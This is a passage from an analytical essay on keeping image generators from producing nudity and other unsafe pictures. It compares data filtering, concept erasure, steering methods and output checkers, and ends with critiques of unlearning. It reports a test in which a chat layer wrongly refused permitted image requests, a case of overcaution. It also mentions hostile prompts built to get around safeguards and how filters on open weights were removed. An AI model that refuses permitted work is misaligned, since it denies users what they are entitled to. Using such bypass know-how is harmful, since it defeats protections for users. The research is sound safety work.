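harmless ones. The filter throws out 47.9 million pictures in all, and about 40% of them are harmless. It has still done a lot of good, since the explicit share of the dataset drops from 3% to about 0.16%.

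A lower threshold would catch more explicit pictures but also discard more harmless ones. If it raised the catch rate to 99% and the share of harmless pictures wrongly flagged to 10%, the filter would miss only 300,000 explicit pictures but discard 97 million harmless ones. For each additional explicit picture it caught, it would discard about 65 more harmless ones. Pictures of people would be discarded disproportionately because a detector is most likely to confuse them with pornography, as one company soon found.

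### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

*Haste Makes Waste?* observes that developers of image generators rarely disclose details of their training data. Stability AI did publish the threshold it used to filter training images for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company trained the model from scratch on part of LAION-5B, keeping only pictures that LAION's detector scored below 0.1. It called this setting conservative, but claimed only that the filter would "partially mitigate" the presence of adult, violent and sexual content.

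Users noticed the change at once. Fortune (2022) reported that the new version made it harder to produce explicit pictures and pictures of celebrities, but that only the first change came from cleaning the training data. The Decoder quoted a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community, who objected that nobody blocks an artist's brush from painting anything. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, replied that users could fine-tune the model on explicit pictures themselves. He added that no critic had explained why it made sense to publish a model that included both explicit content and images of children. Presumably he worried that a model could combine the two.

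The filter had also removed many pictures of ordinary people. Stability AI reported in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the new dataset had improved pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people". Users had to work harder to get good results with human subjects. Version 2.1 therefore came with a less aggressive filter, which the company said still removed adult content but produced fewer false positives.

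Stability AI loosened its filter sharply. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a copy of the model's documentation, records that the company trained version 2.0 for another 55,000 steps with the threshold at 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. For the lower-resolution version, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 extra steps at 0.98. A picture with a score of 0.5, which the detector rates as equally likely to be safe or unsafe, was excluded in November and allowed by December. The company made the change after learning the drawbacks of its first threshold.

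Version 2.0 could still draw nudity. In the earlier count with NudeNet, it produced a little over half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) found a smaller improvement. For the sexual prompts in I2P, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 35% with version 1.4 to 29% with version 2.0. This result is hard to compare with the NudeNet count because the team combined a detector for exposed genitalia with one for pictures that people might find immoral, and the second flags some unobjectionable pictures. Across all seven I2P categories, which include hate and self-harm, the rate barely changed, from 39% to 40%, which is roughly what one would expect from a filter aimed at sexual content.

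Other developers may have made similar choices. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the overall share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year, while nudity stayed flat. They consider this consistent with companies filtering out sexual pictures and mostly leaving other categories alone.

### Filtered and erased models compared

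Gandikota and colleagues counted about a third as many images with exposed body parts from their method, ESD-u, as from Stable Diffusion 2.0, the filtered model. Schramowski and colleagues also got better results than filtering alone by steering version 1.4 away from unwanted content during generation, which reduced the rate for sexual prompts to 6%. Steering the filtered model reduced it to 5%, so the two measures can work together.

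These comparisons provide little evidence about filtering in general, because they involve one company's filter and Stability AI had also changed the text encoder between versions. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test by training the same architecture on different selections from ImageNet, treating its 131 dog classes as allowed and the other 869 classes as restricted. They trained one model on all the classes and another only on the dog classes. They also applied UCE, the closed-form erasure method, to the first model.

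| Model | Restricted class appears on request | Allowed class appears on request | Match with the whole prompt (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 67% | 82% | 0.68 |
| Trained on allowed pictures only | 2% | 80% | 0.48 |
| Trained on everything, then edited with UCE | 7% | 79% | 0.31 |

Filtering did better than erasure on every measure here, though it made the model noticeably worse at following prompts. But the test favours filtering in two ways. Erasing 869 of 1,000 classes is much more demanding than erasing nudity, and every picture in ImageNet is labelled, so the researchers knew exactly which ones to remove. Erasure methods have also improved since UCE. Xiang and colleagues report that, with their October 2026 method, none of seven attacks recovered nudity in more than 0.1% of attempts, although they compared the method only with other erasure methods.

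### Deciding which pictures belong

Creţu and colleagues set out what a filter needs to work. A concept $c$ consists of a property $P_c$ and a labelling function $L_c$, which returns "true" for every picture that shows something with that property. Both parts are easy to specify for garbage trucks, one of the restricted classes in the ImageNet test. Pornography is harder because the property depends partly on why somebody made the picture, which may not be visible in the image itself.

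In practice, developers substitute something visible. *Haste Makes Waste?* counts a generated picture as unsafe if NudeNet detects exposed buttocks, an exposed anus, exposed genitalia or an exposed female breast. If developers used this list to filter training data, they would remove many photographs of breastfeeding, many classical paintings and the illustrations in a textbook on breast surgery. They would keep a picture of two people having sex under a blanket. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia as nudity and deliberately allowed pictures that were merely provocative, so their rule would keep most of the breastfeeding photographs. The classifier in the ImageNet audit gave bikini pictures high scores, although swimwear exposes nothing on either list.

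War photography raises the same difficulty for violence. LlavaGuard, the main detector that Friedrich and colleagues used, has separate categories for violence, for weapons or drugs, and for disasters, and a news photograph of soldiers in a bombed street could fit any of them. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the pictures it flagged in their training data, more than nudity (27.9%) or sexual content (13.7%), so a developer who used it to remove "unsafe" pictures would remove more pictures of weapons and drugs than of anything else.

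Creţu and colleagues wanted to prevent models from producing sexual images of children. A model can combine concepts that it learned separately, so the developer has to remove either all pictures of children or all sexually explicit pictures, not just those that show both. The researchers chose to remove pictures of children, because they judged "sexually explicit conduct" too hard to define for a filter to work well. They still had to decide what counted as a child, and included anyone under 18, as well as paintings, sculptures and pictures of only part of a body.

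They then tested more than 20 ways of detecting children, and none found them all. On one sample of about 10,000 captioned pictures, the best detector found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of those without. Nearly two thirds of the pictures it flagged showed no child. On another dataset, LAION-Face, the best detector would have needed an estimated 11,920 days to label all 34 million pictures one after another. The researchers used a faster one, which missed an estimated 519,000 pictures of children. After tests with a harmless stand-in concept, they concluded that such filtering offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

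Captions are an unreliable way to find these images because people often omit what is visible in the picture. A language model using only the captions found 58.8% of the children in the first sample, compared with 87.9% for the best detector that used the pictures. Simple word lists produce false matches, since a search for "brat" also returns every "celebration". Combining captions and pictures gave the highest detection rates, but also many of the false alarms.

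Searching for an innocent phrase can return sexually explicit pictures. Schramowski and colleagues searched LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, for the 100 pictures closest to the phrase "Japanese body", and did the same for 49 other countries. On average, 22% of the results were nude, and for Japan the figure was over 90%. No sensible list of forbidden words would include "Japanese" or "body", but a filter that analyzes the pictures themselves can help. On prompts of this kind, the rate of inappropriate pictures fell from 36% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 12% with the filtered version 2.0.

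The harm from a mistake also depends on what else the model would have learned from the discarded pictures. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of their training data and found no measurable loss of quality. When Sundara Rajan and colleagues removed about 38% of CC12M, a collection of captioned web pictures, the model's score on a prompt-following test fell from 84.2 to 79.3. The models that Creţu and colleagues trained without most pictures of children had trouble generating playgrounds, and also young women when the prompt asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

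### What audits of LAION found

Abeba Birhane and colleagues audited several of the large collections, including ImageNet and LAION-400M, and later studied hate in such datasets. Friedrich and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the collections contain substantial amounts of pornography, hate speech and stereotyped imagery. Searches like those on LAION-400M can show that such material is present, but they give only a rough idea of how much there is, because the result depends on which searches the auditor thinks of.

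For child sexual abuse material, auditors have a more exact method. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, short codes computed from images that people have already identified as abuse. Auditors can compare these with the hashes of training images without looking at the pictures. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or slightly altered copies.

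David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used both kinds on LAION-5B in 2023. Slashdot's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that he found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that LAION released a cleaned version eight months after withdrawing the dataset.

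LAION's own filters had missed these links. LAION had already conceded, in a remark quoted by 404 Media, that there was "no guarantee" it had caught everything. For the new version, Re-LAION-5B, LAION (2024) used lists of links and image hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group. It removed 2,236 links, about one in every 2.6 million, including the 1,008 from Thiel's audit. LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, claimed only that the dataset no longer contained links to suspected material known to the partner organisations.

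Filtering works best in cases like this, where the developer has a list of particular pictures and experts have already decided what belongs on it. Still, an image that nobody has reported is not on the list, and deleting a link does not change a model that has already trained on the picture. No such list exists for pornography in general. Somebody could compile one, but they would first have to decide whether to include the breastfeeding photographs and the paintings.

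### Building the unwanted picture from harmless parts

Even a perfect list would not solve the problem if a model could produce nudity without having trained on any. In the most careful experiment on this question, Friedrich and colleagues collected about 8 million pictures that other image generators had made, and LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them as unsafe. They trained one model on the whole collection, one on the collection without the flagged pictures, and others with extra copies of the flagged pictures mixed in, keeping everything else the same. Each model then produced 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

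| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe outputs, all nine categories | Nudity | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 7.1% |

Filtering the training pictures cut nudity in the output by about 40% compared with training on the original collection, but most of the unsafe output remained. On harmless prompts, about 1% of each model's pictures were unsafe whatever its training data, so ordinary users would hardly notice the filter.

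The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. They also fitted a curve to their results, with $p$ as the unsafe percentage of the training data and $q$ as the unsafe percentage of the outputs:

$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

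The curve suggests that the filter in the billion-picture example would lower unsafe outputs from about 24.5% to 17.5% by reducing the unsafe share of pictures from 3% to 0.16%. Removing the 1.5 million unsafe pictures that the filter missed would lower unsafe outputs by less than one more percentage point. These figures are rough because the curve comes from one architecture and mostly hostile prompts. But if the curve's shape is right, a developer has little reason to discard tens of millions of harmless pictures to catch the remaining explicit ones.

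Unsafe pictures that LlavaGuard missed could explain the remaining 16.6%. To test this, the researchers ran three more detectors over the collection and kept only the pictures that all four passed. The detectors disagreed, flagging between 1.2% and 12.8% of the same pictures. Training on the strictest selection still gave 13.6% unsafe outputs. This small improvement may be partly luck, since repeated training runs on the LlavaGuard-filtered data gave averages between 14.5% and 19.3%. Using real photographs instead of synthetic ones gave a worse result, with 23.1% unsafe outputs.

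The text encoder could also be a source of unsafe outputs, since others trained it on different data and it stays fixed while the image model learns. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to lose unsafe associations, lowered the rate to 9.6%, so the encoder contributes but doesn't account for everything. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the image model itself can compose unsafe pictures out of safe ones. They inferred this by ruling out alternatives, without observing the process directly, and they relied on detectors whose estimates of the 0% model's unsafe outputs ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Still, I2P-style prompts and beach photographs make the explanation easy to believe, because a model that has learned bare shoulders, bare legs and marble statues has most of what it needs to produce a nude.

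Sundara Rajan and colleagues demonstrated recombination in a small experiment with handwritten digits. They treated 0 to 4 as allowed and 5 to 9 as restricted, and included thick strokes only in the restricted digits. The model still learned to draw thick versions of 0 to 4, though its training data contained none.

One method keeps restricted pictures in the training data so that the model can learn the useful knowledge in them. During training, a language model splits a caption such as "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" into "an assault rifle" and "a dark object resting on sand". Separate attention branches process the two parts, and the developer later detaches the branch for the restricted part. On CC12M, the resulting model scored 82.3 for following prompts, compared with 79.3 for a model trained on filtered data. When prompts asked for restricted content, it produced that content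 1.6% of the time. Somebody must still label the restricted pictures in advance.

The filtered model in that comparison produced restricted content for only 0.11% of such prompts, against 29% for the model trained on everything. Filtering looks much more successful here than it was for Friedrich and colleagues, probably because the targets were different. The restricted categories included weapons and copyrighted characters, but not nudity. A model is unlikely to produce Batman's particular combination of mask, cape and suit by accident, whereas it can produce a naked body without such an unlikely combination of features.

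Further training can also weaken the effect of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues further trained their filtered model on about 3,000 attractive pictures that none of the four detectors had flagged, and unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the model better at drawing realistic pictures, including unsafe ones.

### Tracing an output back to its sources

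Perhaps a developer could avoid defining the concept in advance by working backwards, asking the model for pornography and then finding out which training pictures made it possible. Researchers call this data attribution. The natural definition compares two models, as the exact definition of unlearning does. Let $f(y; A(D))$ measure how readily a model trained on dataset $D$ produces the output $y$. The influence of picture $i$ is then

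$$I_i(y) = f(y; A(D)) - f(y; A(D_{-i}))$$

Calculating each picture's influence exactly would mean training a new model for every picture in the dataset, so any practical method has to estimate it. Even exact values could mislead. If two nearly identical photographs have the same effect on a model, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so each has an influence close to zero. Removing both might change the output completely. A dataset with millions of explicit pictures contains many that can substitute for one another in this way.

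Measuring the effect of a whole group of pictures avoids this difficulty. Friedrich and colleagues essentially did this when they removed all the flagged pictures and trained again. But someone must first decide which pictures belong in the group, and attribution was supposed to replace that decision.

The problem is harder with their strictest model, which still produced unsafe images even though all four detectors had passed every picture in its training data. A perfect attribution method would have to trace those images to pictures that nobody had flagged. If these turned out to be swimwear, sculpture and medical drawings, the developer would know which harmless pictures help a model draw nudes, but would hardly want to delete them all, since that would eventually lead back to the model that cannot draw people.

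Bogen and colleagues also note that researchers do not fully understand how the examples in a dataset relate to the general patterns a model learns from them. Attribution has a clearer purpose when a model reproduces one photograph, because that output has an identifiable source. For a concept, attribution ranks pictures by influence, and the developer must again choose a threshold.

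## The case for filtering prompts and outputs instead

A developer can also intervene when somebody uses the model, without changing the training data or the parameters. A filter can refuse the prompt, steer the image while the model generates it, or block the finished image. The developer doesn't have to trace nudity back to particular training images, and can correct a bad rule without retraining the image model.

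*Safe Latent Diffusion*, which introduced an early steering method, argues that a model needs some knowledge of unwanted content to avoid it. The method takes the model's prediction for words such as "nudity" and steers the picture away from it. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such content from training data. Their results give this advice little support, because steering worked slightly better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data but had not lost the concept. The argument also applies only to steering, since a separate detector can judge a picture without the generator's help, although its makers still need examples of the unwanted content.

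A better argument, I'd say the main one, starts from disagreement about what is unwanted.

Suitable limits on images can depend on the user. Schramowski and colleagues contrast a professional artist with a four-year-old child, and Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) add in *SAFREE* that somebody with post-traumatic stress disorder might find pictures of skyscrapers or the deep sea distressing. A developer who edits the weights has to choose one rule for everybody before release, whereas a service with filters can apply several rules to the same model. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company directs users it identifies as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT with less graphic content and less sexual or violent role-play. A service could also vary its rules by country.

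A filter can also consider why someone wants a picture. In June 2026 IBTimes UK reported OpenAI's guidance that ChatGPT should not generate erotica or extreme gore except in contexts such as science. A model's parameters contain nothing about the purpose of a request. The conversation around the request may include that information, although users can lie about their purpose.

### Screening the prompt

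The simplest filter looks for forbidden words, and it misses a lot. Schramowski and colleagues ran the I2P prompts through a toxicity classifier, which flagged only 1.5% of them, although many more led Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce inappropriate pictures. When they prompted the model with "japanese body", more than 75% of the pictures showed nudity.

Newer filters use a trained text classifier, as *DiffGuard* (2024) does, or a language model that reads the whole request. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers an image generator built into ChatGPT, where the chat model can refuse a request before image generation starts. OpenAI found that adding these refusals to the other safeguards raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered compliance with permitted requests from 94.1% to 85.6%. With equal numbers of hostile and permitted requests, the extra layer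 would turn away about five permitted requests for every unsafe result it prevented. Most people's requests are presumably less borderline than those in the test, so ordinary users would see fewer mistaken refusals.

### Steering the picture while the model generates it

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a term to classifier-free guidance. The developer describes the unwanted content in a text $s$, and the network makes a third noise prediction from it, besides those with and without the user's prompt $c$:

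$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\,]$$

$$\gamma = \mu\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, s) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\,]$$

The safety term $\gamma$ points towards the unwanted content, so subtracting it pushes the picture away. The factor $\mu$ confines the push to the parts of the prediction where the prompt is heading the wrong way. For each number in the prediction, let $d = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, s)$. Then

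$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1,\ k\,|d|) & \text{if } d < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $k$ sets the strength and $\lambda$ is a threshold. (The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the paper's explanation describes a factor capped at 1.)

In the earlier example, the network predicts (1, 0) without a prompt and (3, 1) with one. If it predicts (4, 0) for the unwanted text, the differences $d$ are −1 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the factor is 1 for the first number and 0 for the second, so $\gamma$ is (3, 0). With $\alpha = 7.5$, ordinary guidance would give (16, 7.5). Safe Latent Diffusion gives (1, 0) + 7.5 × (−1, 1) = (−6.5, 7.5), which changes the sign of the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

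Schramowski and colleagues offer their method at four strengths. The weakest waits 15 denoising steps before it intervenes, by which time the layout is mostly fixed, and the strongest starts at once. On I2P, the four settings reduced the rate of inappropriate pictures from 39% to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%, in order of strength. The detectors' false-alarm rate was about 9%, so many of the remaining pictures may have been harmless. Choosing a strength also means choosing how much bare skin is acceptable. The weakest setting may remove nudity from plainly pornographic pictures but leave it in an oil painting. The medium one tended to put a nude figure in a bikini, and the stronger ones in something more like a dress.

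This kind of steering relies on the model's learned associations. The method's Hugging Face page warns that what the model treats as inappropriate leans towards Western, English-language views.

SAFREE changes the prompt's vectors instead. The developer lists unwanted phrases, such as "sexual acts" and "pornography", whose vectors form the columns of a matrix $C$. The program leaves out each token of the prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the others lies from the space that those phrases span. If leaving out a token increases the distance noticeably, that token was pulling the prompt towards the unwanted content. The program then replaces the token's vector $p$ with

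$$p' = P_I\,\big(I - C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}\big)\,p$$

The part in parentheses removes the component of a token's vector that lies along the vectors of the unwanted phrases. If those vectors all point along (1, 0), a token at (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). The matrix $P_I$ then keeps the result within the space spanned by the prompt's word vectors, because vectors from outside that space can degrade the image. SAFREE also uses the new vectors for more of the denoising steps when they differ more from the originals.

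For a busy service, steering with SAFREE is attractive more for its flexibility than its speed. The developer can change the list of phrases at any time, but every picture takes longer. Yoon and colleagues measured 9.85 seconds per picture with SAFREE, compared with 6.78 for a model edited with ESD. ESD needed about 4,500 seconds of training first, so it would make up that time after roughly 1,500 pictures. Editing a model with UCE took about a second.

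### A recent test of steering

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, think that altering selected tokens is not enough, because the text encoder spreads a concept across the whole prompt. (Lu and colleagues had found the same with their puppy.) Semantic Surgery subtracts the concept from the entire prompt embedding $e$:

$$e' = e - \hat\rho\,(e_{\text{erase}} - e_{\varnothing})$$

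Here $e_{\text{erase}}$ is the embedding of the unwanted words and $e_{\varnothing}$ that of an empty prompt. The program estimates $\hat\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, from the angle between the prompt and the direction in parentheses. A prompt that seems to contain the concept gets a value near 1, and the program leaves any prompt below 0.5 unchanged. An optional second stage runs a detector on the finished picture. If the detector finds the concept, the program adjusts the subtraction and generates the picture again.

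Xiong and colleagues tested the method with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the 4,703 I2P prompts. They targeted "nude", "naked", "sexual" and "erotic", and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, which found 751 in the unprotected model's images. A second test used 380 prompts that an attack program had written to get around safeguards.

| Method | Body parts detected, I2P prompts | Attack success rate, 380 hostile prompts |
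|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 149 | 78.68% |
| SAFREE | 82 | 55.80% |
| MACE (edits the weights) | 123 | 3.95% |
| Semantic Surgery | 1 | 1.05% |

The single detection is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers credit much of that result to the second stage. That stage redraws pictures until a detector passes them, so the method will do well when a similar detector scores the results. But the researchers switched that stage off for the hostile prompts, and only about 4 of the 380 succeeded, compared with about 15 for MACE. This is good evidence that steering can match editing, at least against a fixed set of prompts. The older steering methods did far worse than MACE on the same set.

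In *ActErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) intervene deeper in the network. They run pairs of prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one without, and record the activations in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They mark the activations that matter more for the unwanted prompt and, during generation, replace them with averages recorded from harmless prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 665 to 6. The same replacement in the cross-attention layers left 206 detections.

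ActErase can also damage pictures if it replaces too much. A stricter setting lowered the success rate on I2P from 1.9% to 0.42% but raised the FID score, which measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones, from 16.65 to 55.09. The unmodified model scored 17.00.

### Checking the finished picture

The filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion, its safety checker, looks only at the result. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture $x$ into a vector $v(x)$, and the checker compares this with stored vectors $u_i$ for a set of sensitive concepts. It blocks the picture if, for any concept,

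$$\cos(v(x), u_i) > \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is that concept's threshold. *DiffGuard* counts 17 concepts and *UnsafeBench* (2024) counts 20, including "sexual", "nude" and "sex". The checker mainly detects sexual content and nudity, according to *UnsafeBench*, so it offers little protection against violence.

The filter's developers published the vectors but not the words behind them. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5* says they hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Users therefore cannot read the definition that determines whether they see a picture. Boykis (2022), an engineer, got a black image when she asked for dolphins and could only guess why. Schramowski and colleagues found the filter's false-positive rate too high for their experiments but thought the filter suitable for warning users.

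### What hosted services say they do

Large services combine these layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes classifiers that help keep explicit material out of the training data, a language model that checks each request, and a second model that checks all of the image generator's inputs and outputs. It does not mention concept erasure, but a company could edit its weights without announcing it. The card is also only one company's account of one product.

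OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |

These results are for the larger of two models. Most sexual prompts were blocked, while most violent prompts led to a picture that OpenAI considers safe. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193, in which 0.52% would be one picture and the previous version's 2.07% would be four. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant.

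Other services seem to handle risky prompts differently. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro tended to soften a prompt and draw something milder. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocked the request or, when its filter failed, produced highly toxic pictures. On one benchmark, their safe rates were 52% and 40% respectively, and both did badly on violence. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's because the prompts and judges differed.

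Even one company's rules can differ between products. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the API rejected pictures as sexual, although moderation was set to "low" and ChatGPT accepted the same request.

### When users control the model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without any of these safeguards, as users did with the filter in the first Stable Diffusion. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica, a public image site, generated, apparently without restriction, pictures that Stable Diffusion's checker would have withheld. They also acknowledge that someone could reverse the sign of their safety term to build a generator that produces mainly inappropriate pictures.

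Defenders of filtering can reply that most people use hosted services, where the company controls the filters. People create 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). But nobody can count the pictures people generate on their own computers, so this figure does not show what share comes from hosted services. Even if only a small share were generated locally, the harm might not be small, since people who want forbidden pictures have the most reason to avoid a filtered service. The reply is stronger for users who would otherwise come across such pictures by accident.

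Hosted filters fail too, but the company running them can update them for all its users at once. In June 2026, after journalists asked about a prompt that made ChatGPT produce fake pictures of sex-crime scenes, OpenAI added safeguards against it, IBTimes UK reported. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot update the copies people have already downloaded.

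## The case that a concept without boundaries cannot be unlearned

All these approaches need somebody to say what to remove. In a 2025 position paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Bogen and colleagues argue that for many targets nobody can say this precisely enough for an algorithm to carry out the removal. One of the paper's 37 authors, David Bau, also worked on ESD and UCE, so the criticism comes partly from within erasure research.

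Bogen and colleagues divide the things a developer might want to delete into three kinds. Observed information is in the training data itself, like a particular photograph. Latent information is not in the data but follows from it. If the training text mentions that Carlos will be at Susan's house on Thursday, and elsewhere that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may produce the fact that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Higher-order concepts, such as "person", "justice", Cubism and Spiderman, are complicated mixtures of the two. They admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. But a developer can delete only observed information from a dataset, and pornography is a higher-order concept.

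### Five mismatches

The paper's running example for its five mismatches is Spiderman. Bogen and colleagues do not apply them to pornography, as the following paragraphs do.

Suppressing an output does not remove training data. If a law requires the deletion of particular data, a model that merely stops reproducing them would probably not comply. A woman who finds her private photographs in a training set may also want their influence removed, which a lower rate of nudity in the model's pictures would not achieve. A parent who worries about what a child might see cares only about the pictures the model produces. For pornography in general, I think most people are in the parent's position, and Bogen and colleagues suspect that interested parties often really want suppression. The difference between suppression and deletion is therefore a minor problem for erasure unless somebody advertises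 erasure as deletion.

*Position* (2026), a conference paper about language models, would settle the matter by reserving "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of data, with a result approximately indistinguishable from retraining. It would have developers who control outputs call their work output control. Hardly any of the work on nudity would count as unlearning under this definition.

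Removing training data does not reliably suppress an output either. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween may remain. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. Its training data had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did include people's own photographs of him from places such as Disney World, and the model could still draw him. To suppress Spiderman, a developer could also delete pictures of comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, but the model would then lose a great deal that nobody had objected to.

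Pornography has the same problem whether it is defined narrowly or broadly. Deleting only films and photographs from pornographic websites would leave life drawings, beach holiday photos and anatomy textbooks, while deleting all images of bare skin would also remove swimmers, wrestlers and newborn babies.

Pornography seems a better example for the argument than Spiderman. People rarely disagree about whether a picture shows Spiderman, even if they disagree about whether it infringes copyright, so that example mainly shows that a model can rebuild something from related pictures. With pornography, people also disagree about which pictures count.

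A model's output depends on the user's input as well as on the model itself. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records. A user could still enter that person's address and other details, and the model would infer that person's health from what it learned about similar people. With an image generator, a user can describe a body without sexual words or, in many services, upload a photograph to edit. A test that finds no nudity is therefore stronger evidence about the prompts tested than about what the model can do with others.

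A model's outputs are also distinct from how people use them. In the paper's example, a model suggests formulas for new molecules, and whether they help or harm people depends on what a chemist does with them. Similarly, the same nude picture could illustrate an anatomy lecture, appear on an erotic website or be sent to a colleague as harassment. This is a particular problem for pornography, because whether an image is pornographic depends partly on its purpose, and a developer who edits the weights has to decide what to remove before anyone has a purpose for the image.

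Copyright law has a similar difficulty. A parody of Spiderman may be lawful when a close copy sold as a poster is not. Bogen and colleagues point out that even judges struggle to decide what counts as fair use, and think it unreasonable to expect an unlearning method to do better.

Finally, unlearning has unintended effects. Preventing a model from drawing anything too close to Mickey Mouse might also stop it from drawing other cartoon mice. An edit against nudity could similarly damage pictures of breastfeeding or surgery, and researchers have measured such side effects. Bogen and colleagues compare the problem to what the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody knows how to build a computer that can run every program except the harmful ones, and Bogen and colleagues expect general-purpose models to have the same limit.

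### Why retraining gives no yardstick

Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks, partly because it assumes that somebody has already decided which data to leave out. Write $F$ for the set of pictures to forget, $D$ for the full dataset and $A$ for the training algorithm. The reference model is

$$M_F = A(D \setminus F)$$

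where $D \setminus F$ means the dataset without the pictures in $F$. When one patient withdraws from a medical study, there is one $F$ and one standard to meet. For pornography there are as many reference models as there are defensible ways of choosing $F$.

Suppose a narrow rule covers only pictures of sex acts, and a broad rule also covers all nudity, including breastfeeding. In this invented example, a model retrained without the pictures covered by the narrow rule draws a nursing mother in 80 of 100 attempts, and one retrained without those covered by the broad rule does so in 10. A developer then erases "pornography" from the original model, and the edited model draws a nursing mother in 45 of 100 attempts. That is 35 too few under the narrow rule and 35 too many under the broad one. More accurate measurement would not resolve the conflict, because the two rules set different targets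 for the edit.

Bogen and colleagues also raise the difficulty that training involves chance, so two models trained on identical data can produce noticeably different pictures. This seems to me a lesser problem. The exact definition of unlearning compares probability distributions, so a researcher with enough money could train many models and compare the averages, but still could not learn from them whether breastfeeding belongs in $F$.

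A defender of the yardstick could train both reference models and use them as limits. The erased model should draw sex acts no more often than the narrow reference does, and it should draw clothed people as well as the original did. The test would not count breastfeeding, which would fall between the limits. I think this repair is reasonable and shows that vagueness doesn't rule out all measurement, but it requires two full training runs.

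### The objection from free expression

Artists, sex educators and civil-liberties groups object less to the vagueness than to companies' response, which is often to delete too much. They argue that removing a concept from a general tool has an effect similar to a prior restraint, because it prevents lawful pictures as well as unlawful ones before anyone makes them. In American law, a prior restraint is a government order that stops people from speaking or publishing in advance, instead of punishing them afterwards if they break the law.

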